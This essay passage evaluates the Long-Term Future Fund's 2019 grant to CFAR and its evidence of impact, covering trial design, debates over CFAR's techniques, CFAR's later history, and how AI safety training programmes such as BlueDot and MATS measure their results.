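Goodhart's law is a good reason not to pay CFAR for each graduate who joins MIRI, because CFAR would have an incentive to fill its workshops with people who were already on their way there. A comparison group would remove most of that incentive, since people who were going to MIRI anyway would appear in both groups and CFAR would get no credit for them. Goodhart's law is therefore a better objection to CFAR's list of 24, which has no comparison group, than to a controlled study.

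A comparison group doesn't require a simple metric either. CFAR could have approved more applicants than it had places for and filled the last places by lottery. Two years later, experienced researchers could have read the work of the lottery's winners and losers without knowing who had attended, and judged it in as much detail as they liked.

The practical obstacle to a trial is sample size. Suppose that 5% of suitable applicants would go into AI safety anyway and that a workshop doubles this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One group of that size would fill about 14 workshops, and CFAR had only 1,045 alumni. A trial would be more feasible if it used a test that everyone can take, such as a set of forecasting questions. It would need about 175 people in each group to detect an effect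 of *d* = 0.3, which is similar to the better results in CFAR's 2015 survey. CFAR could have managed that over a year or two, although better forecasts would not necessarily mean lower risk from AI.

One reader thought a four-day workshop was well suited to a careful impact evaluation and didn't see why CFAR was hard to measure. Habryka agreed that CFAR should be more legible, but said that choosing which outcomes to measure was difficult, and asked for suggestions. His answer is fair for the effect on AI risk but less convincing for the effect on reasoning, since other researchers had already measured whether short training makes people better forecasters or less biased.

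Habryka had described CFAR as mainly an educational institution. Max Daniel, another commenter, thought such an institution could make itself legible much more easily than one doing cutting-edge research. Habryka replied that schools were a core example of the harm legibility can do. He thought standardised tests had made schools more uniform, even though most of the value comes from a few exceptional results.

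Daniel disagreed that this should be the main criterion for schools. He also thought CFAR ran less risk than schools, because its funders largely shared its goals. He said it could describe what it taught and why, publish attendance figures and keep a list of lessons learned, none of which involves a standardised test. Habryka answered that CFAR had already done at least this much, though he agreed it wasn't enough.

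If Habryka is right that a few exceptional people account for most of the value, an average test score and a count of 24 would both miss much of what CFAR does. A funder would mainly need to know whether CFAR changed the careers of the best two or three, and could investigate that by talking to them, their colleagues and their former supervisors.

### His reasons for trusting CFAR

Since he could not assess CFAR's plans, Habryka fell back on trust in its decisions. He gave four reasons and warned that they probably wouldn't persuade others:

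- He expected Salamon to make a large part of CFAR's future plans. He had learned a lot from her about long-term thinking, and he thought she had made good decisions for CFAR.
- He thought CFAR's culture had strong foundations in the philosophy of science and in Yudkowsky's writings.
- He had made many of his own best strategic decisions at events CFAR organised, or with their help, and thought some of this must carry over to how CFAR made its own.
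- He was excited about several people who intended to complete CFAR's latest instructor training.

The first reason is surprising, because Salamon's apparently reduced role had been one of his worries in the Long-Term Future Fund's April report. He may well have learned over the summer that she was firmly in charge, but he didn't say what he had found out. Even if he was right about her, CFAR had still lost its other founders.

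Habryka's own good decisions are weak evidence, because he was trying to evaluate CFAR's events themselves. Many people would believe they had decided well at a workshop whether it improved their judgement or only made them feel clear-headed and surrounded them with people who agreed. Someone who had attended the same events and found them useless would also be less likely to be running LessWrong and recommending grants to CFAR. The second reason has a similar weakness, since LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's writings and Habryka was crediting CFAR with intellectual roots he shared.

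The fourth reason is the easiest to check, because other people could watch the new instructors teach.

Habryka was much stricter about this kind of evidence elsewhere in the round. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, had published around 60 testimonials, none of them negative. Habryka gave them little weight because an unbiased sample would have included some complaints. He preferred another applicant's approach of asking people to send the Fund their opinions anonymously. The Fund still gave Bye $23,000, and Habryka was impressed by how carefully she organised her work.

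By that standard, CFAR's list of 24 is also a selected sample. It omits people who attended and changed nothing, or who left AI safety afterwards. It is better than testimonials in one respect, because a job at MIRI is a fact rather than a solicited opinion. Habryka's own experience at CFAR events, though, is a single favourable testimonial, and he gave it more weight than Bye's 60. He could reasonably trust his own memory more than a stranger's praise, but the Fund's donors had no such reason.

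The Long-Term Future Fund post contains other contrasts:

| Grant | What the managers wanted or relied on |
|---|---|
| HIPE, which helps UK civil servants have high-impact careers ($60,000) | They hoped for a fuller impact evaluation before any renewal |
| AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers ($41,000) | Habryka would not fund another camp without much more investigation |
| Chris Chambers, who persuades journals to accept studies before anyone knows the results ($36,635) | Habryka relied heavily on a published outside analysis and probably wouldn't have been comfortable without it |
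| David Manheim, for research on AI and international relations ($30,000) | Habryka probably wouldn't have recommended him without his record of open public discussion |

Manheim had also worked on biological risks, a field where Habryka complained that people kept their reasoning secret. Habryka worried about information cascades, in which people adopt each other's beliefs without hearing the reasons for them, and he refused to defer to experts whose thinking he couldn't examine. His trust in CFAR was consistent with this because he knew the organization well. But a donor reading his four reasons couldn't examine the thinking behind them, much as Habryka couldn't examine the thinking of the biorisk experts.

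As in April, the Fund published no second opinion on CFAR. Habryka told a reader that the managers would not make a grant if one of them thought a colleague had a strong conflict of interest and there was no independent evidence for the grant. He had drafted the writeups for both rounds with Ben Pace, who also worked at LessWrong.

Another reader asked whether Habryka had now accepted that CFAR's plans made sense, one of the three outcomes he had predicted in April. He said this outcome came closest, but later added that he wasn't endorsing CFAR's long-term plans. He might still ask for changes in a later round, and CFAR had told him that it would work on being more transparent. The April grant was meant to give him time to learn more, but four months later he was comfortable recommending the same amount and still confused about the plans.

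### What the workshops taught that a book could not

Several readers doubted the workshops themselves. Halstead, a commenter, asked which of CFAR's ideas about reasoning had helped the world, and suggested that the best-known ones weren't new. Halstead said that Double Crux looked like agreeing on which premise you disagree about, and that "Murphyjitsu", in which you imagine that your plan has failed and ask why, was the pre-mortem, an existing technique, under another name.

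Habryka conceded the second point and said CFAR did too. He saw CFAR's job as turning existing research into something people would use. He disagreed about Double Crux, arguing that people rarely hold beliefs as a tidy list of premises, and that many of the premises they could list might turn out to be false without changing their minds. He thought it was more productive to ask what would change someone's mind. He offered to test this by asking one group of people for their premises and another what they would have to observe to change their view.

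That experiment could have shown that the two questions get different answers, but not that Double Crux settles more disagreements. The technique's originality doesn't matter much for the grant, because a donor needs to know whether people who learn Double Crux reason better than people who don't.

When Halstead asked again which ideas were most useful, Habryka listed eight classes, which he said made up more than half of an introductory workshop. From what he had seen, goal factoring had led to the most career changes. He also claimed that Double Crux had directly benefited AI safety by helping Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, and Eric Drexler, who also writes about AI, have a conversation that he thought significantly advanced the discussion of alignment. This was the most specific link between a CFAR technique and alignment research that anyone offered in the comments, but Habryka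 didn't say what the two had settled or why they needed the technique to settle it.

Another class taught Focusing, a method of attending to vague bodily feelings to understand one's emotions. Habryka wrote that it formed the basis of a significant fraction of modern therapeutic techniques and had a good deal of evidence behind it. Daniel looked at a list of 29 types of psychotherapy and guessed that Focusing belonged to between one and three of them. He asked for studies. Habryka then estimated that 20% to 30% of therapy sessions included something similar, and acknowledged that much of his view came from the writings of Eugene Gendlin, who developed the method. Daniel became less sure of his own guess, but also thought less of the evidence for Focusing. The exchange is a small example of why legibility is useful, since a reader with less than an hour to spare could find a weakness in Habryka's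 claim about the curriculum because it was specific.

Halstead also asked why CFAR charged for its advice instead of putting it online. Halstead thought 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, would lose nearly all its value if it replaced its free website with £3,000 retreats. Habryka answered that CFAR reduced or waived the fee for promising people who couldn't pay, and that fees were a basic check on whether it offered anything of value. Fees do show that participants expect to benefit, but people also pay for many courses that have no effect on AI risk.

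Another reader, who had learned most of the same concepts from books, proposed a randomised trial. CFAR would get a few tens of thousands of dollars to write good online material, and the trial would compare people who read it with people who attended a workshop. Habryka was willing to help, but he expected the reading to have little effect by itself because most people wouldn't finish it. He thought this would be a major difficulty in designing the trial. He had often failed to get friends to read about these ideas, and some became interested only after a workshop. Even many staff at CEA had first encountered the material at CFAR.

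The trial could compare everyone offered the reading with everyone offered a workshop, whether or not they finished. If most people abandon the reading, that should count against teaching by text.

The reader accepted that getting people to read was harder than they had thought, and that workshops might be worth the cost for a small group working on existential risk. But the reader still wanted better evidence for decisions involving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and thought CFAR would do more good by spending an extra dollar on research that could change its direction than on more of its usual work. By the reader's highest estimate, a trial would have cost less than two thirds of the grant Habryka had just recommended.

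## What was learned about CFAR and AI safety training from late 2019 to 2026

Four months after Habryka's second recommendation, CFAR's staff spent several days answering questions on LessWrong. In the introduction to *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), they offered to explain why CFAR did a lot of recruiting for AI alignment research but would not be happy doing only that. Salamon's best short description of CFAR's purpose was to help people keep their common sense while thinking about how advanced AI might transform the world. She found that such thinking could disorient people more than losing a childhood religion.

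The session settled one of Habryka's uncertainties, which was how involved Salamon would be in CFAR's strategy. Salamon explained that he had still been confused after talking to her because she had not known the answer herself in April. By December the answer was "lots", so he had been right in August to expect that she would shape CFAR's plans.

One staff member agreed that CFAR had mostly stopped teaching explicit probabilistic forecasting, and now put more weight on generating hypotheses, noticing confusion and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk". A forecasting test would have been the most practical way to measure results in a controlled trial, but by then the workshops barely taught forecasting.

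A staff member also said that CFAR relied heavily on selection effects to find participants, and worried that ordinary marketing would disrupt them. The staff member thought these effects had been necessary for nearly all of CFAR's impact. If so, much of CFAR's value may have come from bringing the right people together, which would still be worth funding but is a different service from teaching people to reason.

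### Money, the pandemic and the end of regular workshops

CFAR found other funding after the April 2019 grant. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $110,000 in August and $150,000 in November. Its winter fundraiser brought in $225,552, slightly above its $200,000 target but far below its $650,000 stretch goal. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operating support. With the private donor's $150,000, these sums total just over $1 million in ten months.

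Other funders were therefore willing to support CFAR, though none of this money had arrived when Habryka feared layoffs in April. The April grant may have carried CFAR through a real funding gap. But what it preserved did not last long. The pandemic, which Habryka couldn't have foreseen, stopped in-person events, and CFAR announced a sabbatical in June 2020.

After a break of nearly three years, CFAR scheduled four workshops in the Czech Republic for autumn 2022. It then held no mainline workshop until November 2025.

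### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that would help with problems like AI risk. She called her account personal guesswork and said others at CFAR had different views.

Salamon's main explanation was poor feedback. CFAR kept or dropped a class mostly based on whether the staff found it convincing and whether participants liked it and seemed changed by it. The staff seldom checked whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a hard problem outside the workshop. Salamon had hoped that AI safety would provide this check, but finding out whether a technique had helped took too long. CFAR could see much sooner whether a technique moved people towards AI safety careers or made them likely to defer to MIRI.

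Her example was Internal Double Crux, in which you hold a conversation between your gut expectations and your more abstract beliefs until you reach a view that every part of you can accept. Salamon led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She designed the technique partly to improve reasoning, drawing on how mathematicians work through a proof until the result feels obvious. But she gave it a prominent place in the AIRCS workshops and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

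Looking back, she suspected that people often used it to talk themselves out of doubts that were correct. A man she calls Bob had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After the exercise he was no longer very worried about burnout and went back to the work. About a year later he burned out again.

This is close to the bias in CFAR's teaching that one of its donors predicted in 2016. Salamon's account is one person's recollection, but she had little reason to invent a story that reflects badly on her own work.

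It also weakens Habryka's argument about legibility. Goodhart's law affected CFAR even without a published target, because its staff could see which classes produced recruits and gave those classes more room. Informal measures can distort an organisation's work as much as published ones, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

The AIRCS workshops had a related problem. Participants couldn't see MIRI's private research, so Salamon wanted them to judge MIRI by how well its staff seemed to think. But she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet when her views conflicted with MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. Programmers deciding whether to work at MIRI therefore saw less disagreement and confusion than existed.

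One reader replied that CFAR had got quite far, and Salamon agreed that it had done some real good. She thought it had introduced many people who became friends or collaborators, and had developed several useful techniques. She described some of the programmes for MIRI's researchers as "pretty fruitful", and said that Focusing, the technique whose evidence readers had questioned in 2019, had sometimes contributed to concrete research progress. She guessed that CFAR had helped the EA movement keep good norms of reasoning, the benefit Habryka had valued most, but she wasn't sure whether its effect had been positive or negative.

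### The new workshops and complaints about the old ones

In September 2025 CFAR announced two pilot workshops and asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid suggesting it was the only one. It charged $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR reported in *november 2025 workshop pilot program* that the first pilot went "quite well". The second was due near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In June 2026 *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

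The new CFAR does not claim to reduce AI risk. In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, CFAR said that it did not choose its work in order to improve how AI turns out, recruit people into AI safety or persuade them to support better AI policy. Salamon wrote in the appeal that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk, mainly because CFAR recruited for MIRI and other safety efforts. The workshops may still help people who work on AI, but a donor who gives for that reason is now relying on a side effect. CFAR also acknowledged that it had not tested most of its material in randomised trials.

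Some people who knew the old workshops opposed their return. Duncan Sabien, who wrote the CFAR handbook and worked there for three years, commented on the September announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had often pursued agendas they didn't make explicit. He estimated that this caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, and he declined to give details. Another commenter said that CFAR had often been very helpful to people, including the commenter, but had also fairly often damaged people's thinking through group pressures.

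In the later appeal, Salamon accepted part of this criticism. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI the whole time, and had paid most attention to participants who might do AI safety work, give money or spread the community's culture. Many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week, and many instructors went through "very hard times". Instructors now work part-time, and CFAR tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not attend, or should at least consult their psychiatrist first.

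Salamon thought the November workshop and a small earlier pilot had avoided the old problem of staff exercising power over participants. This is weak evidence because it is an organiser's impression of two events. Sabien had already said he would put little weight on assurances from the people he was worried about.

### Later checks on the grant and on recruitment

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) was the most direct attempt to check the Fund's 2019 judgements. It covered the grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and rated the results against what the grant was supposed to achieve. Of 23 grants, 11 did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and there was too little information to judge the other six.

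CFAR's grant was in the April round, but Sempere published only category totals and two sample evaluations, neither of them about CFAR. At $150,000, the grant was too large for three of the categories, "as successful as expected" and the two for disappointing grants, which each totaled less than that. It doesn't fit in "more successful than expected" either, because $39,000 of that category's $178,500 went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Sempere must have either put CFAR under "very little information" or left it out as one of five grants with a possible conflict of interest. After two years, CFAR's grant, the largest of the April round, still had no public evaluation. Sempere was surprised that neither the Fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review.

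In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on the long-term future, or were interested in doing so, about what had led them there. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, chose people who had probably been influenced fairly recently, if at all. The survey asked about their life stories and about particular organisations. Leaders of some of those organisations, including CFAR and MIRI, had advised on the design. Open Philanthropy had expected the survey to take two hours, but Rose guessed that the typical respondent spent about three.

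In a similar survey in 2023, 329 people each named the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, which fits Habryka's belief that Yudkowsky's work had been a major source of recruits. CFAR was not on the published list, which included influences named by as few as five people. But CFAR had run few workshops since early 2020, so its absence is weak evidence about its effect before then.

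Like CFAR's own success stories, these surveys can't establish what people would have done otherwise.

### How newer programmes count their graduates

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to make that estimate for its 2022 alignment course. It looked up the 342 people it had offered places and sent them a survey in January 2024. It found that 123 were working about full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when they were accepted.

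Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credited the course only with getting them there sooner and making them more effective. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared these plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its summary rounded this up to all 20. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which would be £7,500 for each of the 20.

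This estimate is more careful than CFAR's list of 24 graduates, but someone's plans in January 2022 are a poor guide to what they would otherwise have been doing in 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and many people with no previous interest in AI started thinking about its risks. Some of the 20 might have been among them even without the course. The true figure could also be higher than 20, because some of the 85 might have given up or found other work without the course.

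BlueDot could have run a better check by also looking up online the 108 of its 450 applicants who received no offer. With groups of this size, it would have had a good chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two groups. The accepted applicants were presumably stronger to begin with, which would make the course look better than it was, but a small gap would still have been a useful warning.

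Other programmes missed the same opportunity. In 2026 a specialist in programme evaluation, who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes had published about their results:

| Published evidence | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomised test | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
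| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |

The auditor proposed comparing applicants just above and just below each programme's cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Selection scores are noisy, so the last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably about equally able. If those just above the cutoff enter AI safety much more often, the programme is the likely cause. Programmes already have the scores, and an evaluator could find most people's jobs and publications online. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

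Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because if an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has changed who does the job without adding to the field. Evaluators would have to ask employers about their other candidates to find this out, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it.

In the comments, a leader of MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, replied that the programme's main aim was to get strong people into the field faster. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The MATS leader opposed admitting people by lottery because mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, and because he thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. The auditor answered that looking back at old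 applications would not change who got in, which seems right.

A harder objection was that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's impact. Someone who had selected applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, said it was run mostly for the best three of about 15 participants. Comparing applicants near the admission cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on those three. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, but accepted that the method is better for deciding whether to add ten places than whether to run a programme at all.

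In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It also said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much more confident in such programmes. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. One of the team's grantmakers argued that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on important work almost doubles your own lifetime impact. The main evidence was the 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences.

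That shows the programmes reach the people Coefficient Giving wants to reach, but the funder chose whom to ask and was asking about projects it had paid for. One supporter of the case said that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner. Jessica Taylor had said something similar about CFAR. The evidence that programmes help people contribute sooner is generally better than the evidence that they bring in people who would never have come otherwise. If advanced AI is only a few years away, though, an extra year of someone's work could be worth a lot.

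### Whether more safety staff lowers the risk

The multiplier argument also depends on the recruits doing useful work. If their work increases the risk, recruiting more of them increases the harm. Counts of graduates usually don't reflect this. For example, CFAR's 2019 list included people at MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind without distinguishing between them.

Arguably, people who put safety first should leave the companies building the most advanced AI. If so, a programme should not count a job on such a company's safety team as a success, and perhaps should count it as a loss. Salamon has moved somewhat towards this view. In CFAR's 2025 appeal, she hoped that teaching people to trust their own judgement might reduce the rationality community's "tendency to enable AI companies".

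Safety work can increase risk if it makes a company willing to do something more dangerous. For example, training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, but a company may then release a more capable model than it otherwise would. The MATS leader who replied to the audit noted that people in the field seriously disagree about whether this method has been good for safety. Respected safety researchers may also make a company look more careful than it is, which could help it attract staff and avoid regulation.

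The case for staying is that insiders, unlike outsiders, can study a model before its release, build safeguards into it and object while the company can still change its plans. If they resign, the company may replace them with people who care less about the risk. This argument is strongest for someone who can delay a release or publish unwelcome findings, and much weaker for someone whose work mostly makes the product easier to sell. It also applies better to one person leaving than to a large group, because a company would struggle to replace a whole team at once.

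Whether a graduate's job reduces AI risk probably depends on the job itself, not just on the employer. Training programmes could learn more by asking graduates at AI companies to name a decision their work had changed, then checking with colleagues who were involved. A graduate delaying a dangerous release would be much better evidence of lower risk than another graduate joining a safety team.
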